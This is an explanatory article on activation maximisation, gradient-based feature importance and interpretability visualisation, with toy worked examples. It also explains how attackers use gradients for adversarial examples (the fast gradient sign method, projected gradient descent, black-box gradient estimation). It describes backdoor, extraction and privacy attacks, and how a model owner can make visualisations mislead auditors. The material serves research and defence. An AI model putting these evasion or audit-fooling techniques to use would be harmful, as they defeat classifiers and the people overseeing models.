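# Activation maximisation and feature importance: finding which input elements drive a neural network, and how attackers use the answer

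## Units, activations, gradients and attackers

Activation maximisation and feature importance are two ways of finding out what drives the output of a neural network. Activation maximisation searches for an input that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. Feature-importance methods start from one input, such as a photograph, and score its pieces by how much each matters to the network's answer. Researchers developed both to make networks easier to understand, mostly by working on image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input for both. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two groups independently discovered, also in 2013, that using this sort of derivative is an efficient way to make a classifier fail.

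### A network small enough to compute by hand

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns one number per class. An input element is any part of the input that someone can change separately, such as a pixel, an image region, a word or a column of a table. Layers of units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), then applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards.

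Take an image of two pixels, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Let the network have two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The unit h₁ stays at zero unless the two pixels together are fairly bright. The unit h₂ responds only when the left pixel is brighter than the right one, which makes it a crude edge detector. The output layer then computes a score for each of two classes, "bright" and "other":

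z(bright) = 4h₁

z(other) = 2h₂ + 1

Given the image (0.9, 0.6), the hidden units output 0.5 and 0.3, the class scores are 2.0 and 1.6, and the network classifies the image as "bright". The number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation, so the activation of h₁ here is 0.5. A unit can be a single hidden neuron, a class output, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in an image) or a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. Simonyan and colleagues used the same kind of arithmetic with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images.

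Class scores can be any size, so most classifiers finish with a step called softmax, which turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(c) = e^z(c) / Σ e^z(i)

For the two-pixel image this gives "bright" a probability of about 0.60 and "other" about 0.40.

### The input gradient, before and after softmax

Training adjusts the weights by working out how the error changes with each of them. To study a trained network, we instead hold the weights fixed and work out how fast an output changes with each input element. The list of these rates is the input gradient. Near the input (0.9, 0.6), raising either pixel by a tiny amount raises h₁ by the same amount and z(bright) by four times as much, so the gradient of z(bright) is (4, 4). Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes all these rates in one backward pass, however many pixels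 there are.

After softmax, the probability of "bright" depends on the gap between its score and the score for "other", which has gradient (2, −2). The probability's gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of that gap, or about 0.24 × (2, 6) = (0.48, 1.44). The two pixels had equal gradients before softmax, but now the right pixel's is three times the left's. The left pixel feeds h₂ as well as h₁, so brightening it also raises the score for "other", which offsets part of the gain for "bright".

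Researchers disagree about which gradient to use. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score, because a search that maximises the probability can succeed by lowering the other classes' scores. In the toy network, moving the pixels from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3) raises the probability of "bright" from 0.14 to 0.27, while z(bright) stays at zero throughout. The probability rises only because the evidence for "other" falls. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) contains the same warning about computing importance scores from the final probabilities, since a fall in a class's probability can mean weaker evidence for that class or stronger evidence for a rival.

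Lerma and Lucas (2023), by contrast, generally favour the gradient after softmax in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* Adding the same quantity to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the gradients of the scores. If the toy network added 10x₁ to both of its scores, it would return the same probabilities for every possible image, but the gradient of z(bright) would go from (4, 4) to (14, 4), and the left pixel would look dominant. Two networks with identical behaviour would then get different explanations. Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods that suffer when gradients vanish. When p is 99.9%, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001, so the gradient after softmax is very small.

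*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers (2025)* still describes the choice between the raw score and the probability as debated. The better choice seems to depend on the question. The raw score suits asking what counts as evidence for a class, and the probability suits asking why this class beat the others. An importance score is hard to interpret until its author says which output it refers to.

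### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" has several meanings in this field, which probably causes more confusion than any of the formulas. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) uses it for the pixels of an image. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in later work, where "feature" sometimes means a component inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve.

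In the toy network, the pixels x₁ and x₂ are input elements. "Left brighter than right" is a learned feature, the pattern that unit h₂ responds to, and no single pixel contains it. Unfortunately, the established names use "feature" for both. Feature importance scores input elements, while feature visualisation, the usual name for the image that activation maximisation produces, shows a learned feature.

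In large networks, a unit rarely matches one pattern this neatly, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four objects that researchers now call features: neurons, directions, nodes in a circuit, and the elements of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations using a large dictionary of directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature more strictly, as a structure in the space of activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on it. Even under this definition, a concept may have more than one feature. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

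### Three questions about an input

A local question concerns one prediction, such as why the network called a particular image "bright". A global question concerns how a unit behaves over all possible inputs. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds of explanation. Their class images are global because they belong to no particular photograph, while their saliency maps (importance scores for pixels, shown as a picture) are local, each explaining one photograph and one class.

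The methods in this field answer three different questions, and the toy network gives a different sort of answer to each.

1. *Which input excites this unit most?* This is the global question that activation maximisation addresses. For h₁ the answer is two white pixels, (1, 1). For h₂ it is a white pixel beside a black one, (1, 0).
2. *What changes if this element is missing?* Removal-based importance puts a stand-in value, the baseline, in place of the element and measures the change in output. With black as the baseline, removing either pixel of (0.9, 0.6) takes z(bright) from 2.0 to 0.
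3. *What changes if this element moves slightly?* Gradient-based importance reads the answer off the input gradient, which is (4, 4) for z(bright).

The gradient describes the effect of small changes to the image, so it can give a wrong estimate of the effect of blackening a pixel, which is a large change. In the example, a slope of 4 over a distance of 0.6 predicts that blackening the right pixel will lower the score by 2.4 points, and the same calculation gives 3.6 for the left pixel. The actual drop is 2.0 in both cases, because h₁ reaches zero partway and cannot fall any further.

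Activation maximisation has a different limitation. It considers every input but reports only the one that activates the unit most, so we can know that h₁ responds most strongly to (1, 1) without knowing how it responds to a dim image.

The methods also need different kinds of access to the model, which matters a good deal when the person using them is an attacker. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that removal works on any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs, whereas gradient methods assume that the model is differentiable.

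### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Papernot and colleagues write the search for one as a constrained optimisation. Given an input x, a model F and a wrong answer y*, find the smallest change δ that produces that answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) = y*

The bars stand for some measure of size, perhaps the largest change to any one pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turn the problem round. They fix in advance a set S of changes the attacker may make, and look for the change in that set that does most damage:

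maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here y is the correct answer and L is the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. The set S is meant to contain changes that a person would not notice or would not mind, though a bound on pixel changes only roughly captures such changes.

In the toy network, "bright" leads "other" by 0.4 for the input (0.9, 0.6). Darkening both pixels by 0.06 changes the answer to "other", with scores of 1.60 for "other" and 1.52 for "bright". Brightening the left pixel and darkening the right by the same amount leaves "bright" ahead, 2.0 to 1.84. Since changes of the same size can have different effects, the attacker needs to know whether to brighten or darken each pixel, and can work this out from the gradient.

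*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) named the one-step attack the fast gradient sign method. It moves every input element by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss, giving x + ε·sign(∇L). The iterated attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller such steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back into S if it falls outside.

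A tiny change to each pixel can affect a unit much more in a photograph than in a two-pixel example, because the effect grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for a linear unit with n weights of average magnitude m, a one-step change of size ε shifts the activation by ε × m × n. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after a one-step attack with ε = 0.25, where 1 is the distance from black to white.

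This argument is correct for a linear model. The attack also works on deep networks, but the argument is less convincing as an explanation there. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that inputs and their one-step adversarial versions lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one.

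Very small nonlinear networks also have this problem. Papernot and colleagues trained one with two inputs and two hidden units to compute logical AND, with inputs rounded to the nearest whole number. The inputs (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43) both round to (1, 0), so both should give 0. The network returned 0.11 for the first and 0.95 for the second. They found such pairs by looking where the derivative of the output with respect to the input is large.

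All of this is closely related to activation maximisation. Nguyen and colleagues observe that searching for an input that strongly activates a class output easily produces an adversarial example if the search starts from a real photograph instead of random noise.

### What an attacker may want and may know

Papernot and colleagues rank attackers' goals by ambition, from lowering the model's confidence, to causing any misclassification, to forcing a class the attacker chooses. NIST calls attacks with these goals evasion attacks, and they happen after training. An attacker who can tamper with the training data may instead plant a backdoor, which makes the trained model misclassify any input containing a trigger pattern. The attacker must also be able to add the trigger to later inputs.

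Other attackers try to copy the model or obtain private data, rather than change the model's predictions. In model extraction, they train a surrogate to imitate the model's answers. In membership inference, they try to determine whether a given person's record was in the training set, and in reconstruction, also called inversion, they try to recover the contents of a record. NIST classes all of these as privacy attacks. It has a further category for attacks that disrupt a service, but importance scores play little part in those.

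How hard this is depends on what the attacker knows. White-box access means knowing the model's weights, and NIST's definition also includes the architecture and training data. An attacker who has the weights can routinely calculate every gradient above. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access covers the cases in between.

A black-box attacker can still estimate gradients if the model's answers include scores. For example, if raising x₁ by 0.01 moves z(bright) from 2.00 to 2.04, the slope is 4. Estimating every slope this way takes an extra query per pixel, but according to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the service returns only a label, the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label changes. Alternatively, the attacker can build an adversarial example on a surrogate model, which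 often fools the target too.

Explanations complicate this ranking. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attacks that exploit explanations and argues that "black-box" is too coarse a label, because it combines what the attacker knows about the model with what the service discloses. A service can keep its weights secret and still return an input gradient with every prediction. For a linear model, one such gradient is the full list of weights. The attacker doesn't need a service that offers explanations, either. Oksuz and colleagues also include attackers who compute their own explanations from the target's predictions, obtain a report meant for another customer, have insider access, or download a simplified model that the owner has published as a global explanation.

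Pachl, Langer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack in *A View on Vulnerabilites*. In the first, the attacker manipulates the explanation. For example, someone could alter a medical scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, causing a radiologist to take the biopsy from the wrong place. In the second, called an explanation-guided attack, the attacker uses importance scores or feature visualisations to decide which input elements to change, what trigger to plant or what to query next.

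## Activation maximisation: searching for the input a unit responds to most

Activation maximisation turns the question of what a unit responds to into an optimisation problem. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on the input x. With the network's weights fixed, the aim is to find

x* = argmax a(x)

which means the input x at which a(x) is largest. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method under this name. They reasoned that the pattern a unit responds to most could be a good first description of what the unit does.

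A researcher can search existing images for x*, or synthesise a new image by repeatedly adjusting its pixels. Erhan and colleagues considered the first approach needlessly restrictive, but researchers still use both.

### Searching a dataset

To search a dataset, a researcher runs every image through the network, records the unit's activation, and keeps the images with the highest activations, often the top nine. The results are real photographs. The researcher can also look at images with moderate activations, whereas synthesis usually produces only an extreme case.

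Photographs contain more than one thing, so it can be unclear which one a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit whose top image shows a bird on a branch, where the unit could be responding to either. The top nine images may also show only one of several patterns that excite the unit, and the dataset may not contain the most exciting pattern at all.

The activation threshold used to select images can also change what a unit appears to respond to. When high activations are rare, many of the images above a given threshold lie only just above it, and raising it slightly can discard much of the sample. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a two-dimensional simulation in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, so it's unclear how often it misleads people who work with photographs.

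Synthesis avoids some of these problems. If someone builds an image from scratch to excite a bird unit, a branch should only appear in it if branches raise the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation can separate the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. Synthesis can also work without the training data, which a model's owner may not release. However, it needs gradients, and getting them usually requires the weights.

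### Gradient ascent on a linear unit

Take a unit that outputs a weighted sum of two pixels, with weights 3 and 4:

a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂

The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so moving in that direction always raises the activation. The activation is 25 at the input (3, 4) and 250 at (30, 40). It has no maximum, so the problem needs a constraint. Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm of the input, ‖x‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

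Suppose the input x can have a norm of at most 1. The activation equals ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos θ, where w is the list of weights and θ is the angle between w and x, so the best input has norm 1 and points in the same direction as w. Dividing the weights (3, 4) by their length, 5, gives the input (0.6, 0.8), and the activation there is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

The best input for the same unit depends on the constraint. If each pixel can range from 0 to 1, the best input is (1, 1), with activation 7, and the picture no longer shows that the second pixel has the larger weight. If the absolute values of the pixels can add up to at most 1, the best input is (0, 1), and the first pixel looks irrelevant.

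Gradient ascent finds the norm-1 input that maximises the activation step by step. In this example, it starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 3, and uses a step size η of 0.1.

1. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the input, which is (3, 4).
2. Move the input along it, x ← x + η∇a(x), which gives (1.3, 0.4).
3. Rescale the input to norm 1, which gives about (0.96, 0.29), with activation 4.04.
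4. Repeat until the activation hardly rises. The next two rounds give 4.56 and 4.80.

For a unit in the first layer, the input that activates it most is always proportional to its weights, so no search is needed. Deeper units take their inputs from other units, so their weights don't form an image. Gradient ascent on the input still applies, but the gradient changes with the input, so backpropagation has to recompute it at every step.

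Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels and, after each step, rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in their dataset. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end. Some researchers stop when the activation levels off or passes a chosen value, and others run a fixed number of steps, such as the 2,560 that Olah and colleagues ran.

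A deep unit's activation can have many local maxima, and ascent from different starting points could end at different ones. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit in small networks trained on handwritten digits or patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues report that this often happens in later work too. This makes the results repeatable, but rerunning the search is therefore a poor way to find other inputs that activate the unit.

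Researchers can look for other patterns by starting from the averages of different clusters of training images, or by synthesising several images at once and penalising similarity between them. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that, judging from a single image, seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When they synthesised varied images, some had no eyes, and the common element seemed to be fur. A dataset search broadly supported this, and also turned up a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

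### Choosing what to maximise

A search can also maximise the activations of a whole layer or a single channel. Maximising a channel tends to produce an image that repeats the same pattern, because every copy adds to the total activation. Olah and colleagues maximised channels to make most of their pictures.

For a class output, researchers usually maximise the raw score rather than the probability, because the search can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability and got less distinct pictures. Olah and colleagues found the same but were less sure of the reason, since softmax might make the optimisation harder. They tried an equivalent objective that is usually easier to optimise, and it did no better than the probability itself, which is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

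Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, perhaps even higher, because the two antelopes look alike. They recommend maximising the probability or its logarithm to find what distinguishes one class from the others. According to Olah and colleagues, the probability also works well when a strong model of natural images guides the search.

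### Why unconstrained ascent produces noise

On an image of realistic size, plain gradient ascent usually produces something like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image that a network classifies as a bell pepper, although no person would recognise it as one. These patterns are usually called high-frequency because the brightness changes rapidly from one pixel to the next.

The objective does not favour natural images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, but gradient ascent can adjust each pixel separately, and the tiny adjustments add up as they do in an adversarial example.

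The network's architecture also adds a pattern to the image. Many networks shrink the image by sliding a small window across it in steps of two pixels. If the window is three pixels wide, every second pixel in a row falls inside two windows and the rest fall inside one. In two dimensions, some pixels fall inside four windows and others inside only one. Pixels in more windows tend to get larger gradients, so each step of the ascent adds a faint checkerboard to the image. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation for the noise, though they say they don't fully understand it.

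### Penalties, random shifts and frequencies

Many remedies subtract a penalty R(x), or regulariser, that is large for unnatural images:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty R(x). Zhou and colleagues show that using this penalty amounts to assuming, before looking at the network, that an image's probability is proportional to e^(−λR(x)). This assumption is called a prior. The finished picture reflects both the unit's response and the prior, so we need to know what each remedy adds.

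Simonyan and colleagues used the squared norm, ‖x‖², as the penalty. For the linear unit this gives the input (3, 4)/(2λ), so λ = 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8) again. The penalty favours low contrast but does not reduce the noise, because shuffling an image's pixels leaves its norm unchanged.

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has the same norm as 0, 0, 1, 1, but its total variation is 3 instead of 1. Penalising total variation therefore reduces noise, but it also removes genuine edges and fine textures, so a smooth picture is weak evidence that the unit responds most to smooth inputs. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. A bilateral filter does less damage because it smooths the image while preserving its edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers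 and got clearer pictures by combining them.

With random transformations, the researcher instead shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. Suppose a unit has weights (1, −1, 1, −1). The input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives an activation of 2, but shifting it by one pixel gives (0, 1, 0, 1) and an activation of −2. Over many random shifts, the gains from such a fine pattern cancel, while a patch fifty pixels wide barely changes when it moves by one pixel, so it can keep growing.

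Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. This assumes that small movements shouldn't matter. That is reasonable for most objects, but it would hide a unit's dependence on a fine pattern in an exact position.

Olah and colleagues also changed the way they described the image. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the Fourier transform converts between pixels and waves. Instead of adjusting pixels, they adjusted a list of wave coefficients z and computed the image as

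x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and w is larger for broad waves. If w is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, plain gradient ascent moves the broad wave 100 times as far for the same gradient, because w enters once when computing the gradient and again when turning z back into an image. They chose w to match the way natural images divide their energy among frequencies, and adjusted the colours in a similar way.

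This parametrisation favours broad shapes by letting them develop sooner. Unlike a penalty, it doesn't change which image has the highest activation. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different local maximum. The activation kept rising slowly even after very many steps, which suggests that the search never finishes. If so, the speed at which different shapes develop affects the resulting image.

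The techniques that make the picture recognisable also lower the activation. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the Fourier method to FlexiViT, an image classifier. The class scores averaged 12.4 without random transformations and 3.2 with them. The activation from a recognisable picture is therefore usually far below the true maximum.

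### Borrowing a model of natural images

Even with these remedies, an image for "bell pepper" tends to contain scattered pieces of pepper rather than one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network ever learned the whole shape, or only local details such as shiny green skin. The scattering may instead come from the search, since adding another piece is an easy way to raise the score.

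A generator network produces whole objects. Researchers first train a network G to turn a short code, 4,096 numbers in this case, into an image that looks as much as possible like a photograph. They then search over codes instead of pixels:

h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

The gradient passes back through the network under study and then through the generator. Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, so the images stay coherent. In their comparison, Nguyen and colleagues judge the generator's images to have the most natural colours and shapes, though they call this subjective.

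But the generator can't show whether the classifier responds to the whole pepper or only to its skin. It learned from photographs of whole peppers, so it would probably draw a whole pepper in either case. Olah and colleagues and Fel and colleagues object more generally that nobody can tell which parts of such a picture come from the generator.

Fel and colleagues wanted recognisable pictures of large networks without a generator. They found that the Fourier method, when applied to a vision transformer (a newer architecture, described below), puts much more energy into high frequencies than photographs contain. They hadn't seen this in older networks such as VGG. Their solution uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude, meaning its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. They fixed every magnitude r at its average over a large set of photographs and searched only over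 the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitude of each frequency in the image because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The search can then move edges and shapes around but cannot add high-frequency energy. Six other classifiers recognised 48% to 84% of the resulting pictures of a vision transformer's classes, compared with 25% to 62% for the Fourier method.

This prior forces the same mixture of broad and fine detail on every picture. The pictures for a unit that responds to clear sky and a unit that responds to gravel will both have the frequency content of an average photograph. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a network has learned, including spurious patterns, may require images that depart from this average.

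### Matching real images instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference images, rather than simply maximising a unit's activation. The reference images are photographs of the class or, for a hidden neuron, the image patches that activate it most.

For each channel, the method sorts the activations of the new image and of the references, then compares them in order. Suppose a channel responds to beaks and has four positions. A photograph of one bird might give (0, 5, 0, 1), while a synthetic image with beaks all over it gives (5, 5, 0, 5). Sorted, these become (0, 0, 1, 5) and (0, 5, 5, 5), and the mean squared difference is 10.25. An image with activations (5, 1, 0, 0) has no error, since the position of the beak doesn't matter. The loss therefore penalises the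 repetition that maximising a channel encourages.

Reference images of birds often also contain grass. Görgün and colleagues use feature importance to keep the grass out of the visualisation of a neuron that responds to beaks. They multiply each activation by a score for how much it contributes to that neuron.

They tested the class pictures on the network under study and on CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model classified as the intended class, with a convolutional network and a large vision transformer as the networks under study.

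| Source of the images | ResNet50: same network | ResNet50: CLIP | ViT-L-16: same network | ViT-L-16: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21 | 7 | 25 | 2 |
| Fixed magnitude | 29 | 13 | 44 | 4 |
| Matched activations | 99.9 | 67 | 99.8 | 68 |
| Photographs | – | 69 | – | 65 |

The Fourier and fixed-magnitude images do badly even on the network whose class score they were meant to raise, so a high raw score for a class evidently doesn't guarantee that it outscores the other classes. The fixed-magnitude method's low CLIP scores contrast with Fel and colleagues' results on other classifiers, so these figures probably depend a lot on the settings and on the model used to evaluate the images.

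The matched pictures are much easier to recognise, but this is not surprising, because the method aims for activations taken from photographs of zebras. A class picture made this way seems closer to a summary of how the network encodes zebra photographs than to a picture of what raises the zebra score most. The importance weighting narrows this gap for hidden neurons.

Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a sample of images. They argue that the most probable point in a distribution can be unrepresentative even if the prior is perfect. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 400 tails.

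Let p(x) be the probability of x among natural images. Zhou and colleagues draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(βa(x))

which stays as close as possible to natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, for a given average activation. Imagine that only three images exist. An ordinary photograph has probability 0.99 and activation 0, a photograph of the unit's pattern has probability 0.01 and activation 5, and a piece of noise has probability one in a million and activation 10. Plain activation maximisation would choose the noise. With β = 1, sampling gives the pattern 59% of the time, the ordinary photograph 40% and the noise 1%. With β = 2, the noise comes back 69% of the time, so it still matters how hard one pushes.

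Nobody can write down p(x) for real images, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, they also adjust the image to raise the activation. In a test on 100 learned features, raters scored from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept. The human average was 2.92 for the diffusion method and 1.92 for the fixed-magnitude method. However, there were only four human raters, and a concept that the images convey clearly may not be the one the feature responds to.

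The realism comes from the diffusion model, so the objection to generators applies here too. Zhou and colleagues accept that their prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. They are more critical of methods that search for a text prompt and use a diffusion model to generate the image from it, because these methods can only produce patterns that a prompt can describe.

### Transformers and directions

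A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers (a token), and passes information between tokens at every layer. It has no convolutional channels, so *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) picks one position in the token's list, combines the values at that position across all tokens, and maximises the result with the Fourier method and random transformations.

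In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, the early layers produced edges and fine textures, and later layers produced honeycombs and grids, then fur and eyes. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, describes a similar progression in another convolutional network. The early layers of the transformer also produced dots and stripes. At the output, both kinds of network produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's pictures were more diffuse.

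Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the diffuse look to the way transformers combine information from the whole image, but it could also come from the search method. Fel and colleagues found that the Fourier approach lets in too much high-frequency energy on transformers, and the matched pictures by Görgün and colleagues show distinct objects for transformers too. A difference between two networks' pictures is informative only if the prior works equally well on both.

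Researchers can also maximise activation along a direction instead of the activation of a single neuron. If f(x) is the list of activations in a layer and v is a direction, the simplest objective is the dot product f(x) · v. *Probing the Probes* (2025) divides this by the length of f(x), so that only the direction of f(x) matters. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), the activations (6, 8) point exactly along v, but their dot product with v is 10, while that of (30, 0) is 18. After the division, the values are 1 for (6, 8) and 0.6 for (30, 0). Optimising this objective alone again produced high-frequency artefacts, and random transformations were again used to remedy them.

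With a sparse autoencoder, the search maximises the activation of one entry in its dictionary. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise, runs the image through the network and then through the autoencoder's encoder, and passes the gradient back through both. It combines a squared-norm penalty, total variation and random transformations, so all three priors shape its pictures. Zhou and colleagues studied similar dictionary entries in a convolutional version of the vision model DINOv3.

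### Text

Gradient ascent changes the input in small steps, which is impossible with words. A language model converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient ascent can adjust these numbers, but the result usually isn't the embedding of any token.

Suppose a unit computes 3e₁ + 4e₂ from a two-number embedding, and the vocabulary contains "cat" at (0.9, 0.1), "dog" at (0.2, 0.8) and "tax" at (−0.5, 0.3). Gradient ascent with the embedding's norm fixed at 1 leads to (0.6, 0.8), which doesn't match any of the three words. Trying all three gives activations of 3.1, 3.8 and −0.3, so "dog" activates the unit most. This search is easy for one token, but ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have about 10⁴⁷ combinations, which is too many to try.

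One substitute is to change one token at a time. The searcher uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would raise the activation, then runs the network on the most promising sentences and keeps the best. The estimate is exact for the linear unit, but in a deep network changing a word is a large jump and the estimate can be badly wrong, so it has to be checked by running the network. Text also needs its own prior, such as a penalty on improbable sentences, because otherwise the search can end in a meaningless string of tokens.

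The other substitute is to go back to dataset search. *Feature Visualization*, a textbook chapter with the same title as the article by Olah and colleagues, describes how researchers studied a text model's neurons by looking at their activations on the training data. Some neurons fired at the ends of lines and others inside web addresses.

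## What activation-maximising inputs show about a network

An activation-maximising picture establishes one thing directly. Anyone can run the network on the picture and confirm that the unit responds strongly. That is enough for someone who only wants an input that drives the unit, such as an attacker. Researchers usually want to conclude that the pattern in the picture is what the unit detects in ordinary photographs, and this needs several further premises:

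1. The pattern comes from the unit, not from choices the researcher made when setting up the search.
2. The network processes the picture in much the same way as photographs that contain the pattern.
3. The unit's response to its best input is a good guide to its response to other inputs.
4. The unit responds to only one kind of pattern.
5. People who look at the picture recognise the right pattern in it.

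Regularisers make it hard to tell what in an image comes from the unit, and small choices about the search can make it harder. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, studied a network that predicts how strongly regions of the human brain will respond to an image. For a region that responds to faces, the search reached a predicted activation of 0.339 with grey images and 0.343 with colour images. Both searches produced a recognisable face, but the colour version also had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture. The activations are almost the same, so they don't show whether the region responds to the texture.

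Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. Their formal definition covers the opposite failure, where two units have the same picture but behave differently. In either case, the picture is not a reliable guide to the unit's behaviour. Someone who controls the model can make a unit's picture misrepresent its normal behaviour, so the researchers advise regulators not to rely on these pictures when auditing a model that another party trained.

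### The path through the layers

Most models have no such adversary, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary model, the image classifier Inception-V1. They visualised its class outputs with the method of Olah and colleagues. Class outputs suit the test because we know what each one is supposed to detect. A good visualisation for "cat" should contain typical cat features, so it should activate many of the units that a cat photograph activates, such as a unit for paws.

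They compared activations layer by layer using Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the units from least to most active. For example, if two cat photographs give activations of (5, 3, 1, 0) and (9, 4, 2, 1) in a layer of four units, the order is the same and the correlation is 1. A picture that gives (0, 1, 3, 8) reverses the order, so its correlation with either photograph is −1.

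Geirhos and colleagues then rescaled the correlations in each layer so that a visualisation scores 1 if it is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 if it is only as similar to them as photographs of other classes are. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.3 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and the cat visualisation, the visualisation scores (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

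Comparing every pair of images would have taken about 1,800 years at the researchers' computing speed, so they drew ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. The visualisations' similarity scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

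Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since an image of a cat in strange colours still shows a cat. The low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, because Olah and colleagues describe units there as responding to parts of objects. The rise in scores near the end is not very reassuring either, because the search directly raises the class output, so the activations just before it probably have to become more cat-like whatever happens in earlier layers.

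This evidence comes from only one network, one visualisation method and one kind of unit, so hidden units might do better. Geirhos and colleagues treat passing the check as necessary but not sufficient, since a method that passes may still mislead in other ways. For example, photographs that strongly activate a unit pass automatically, because the network processes them like any other photographs, but they have problems of their own.

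### What a maximum implies about other inputs

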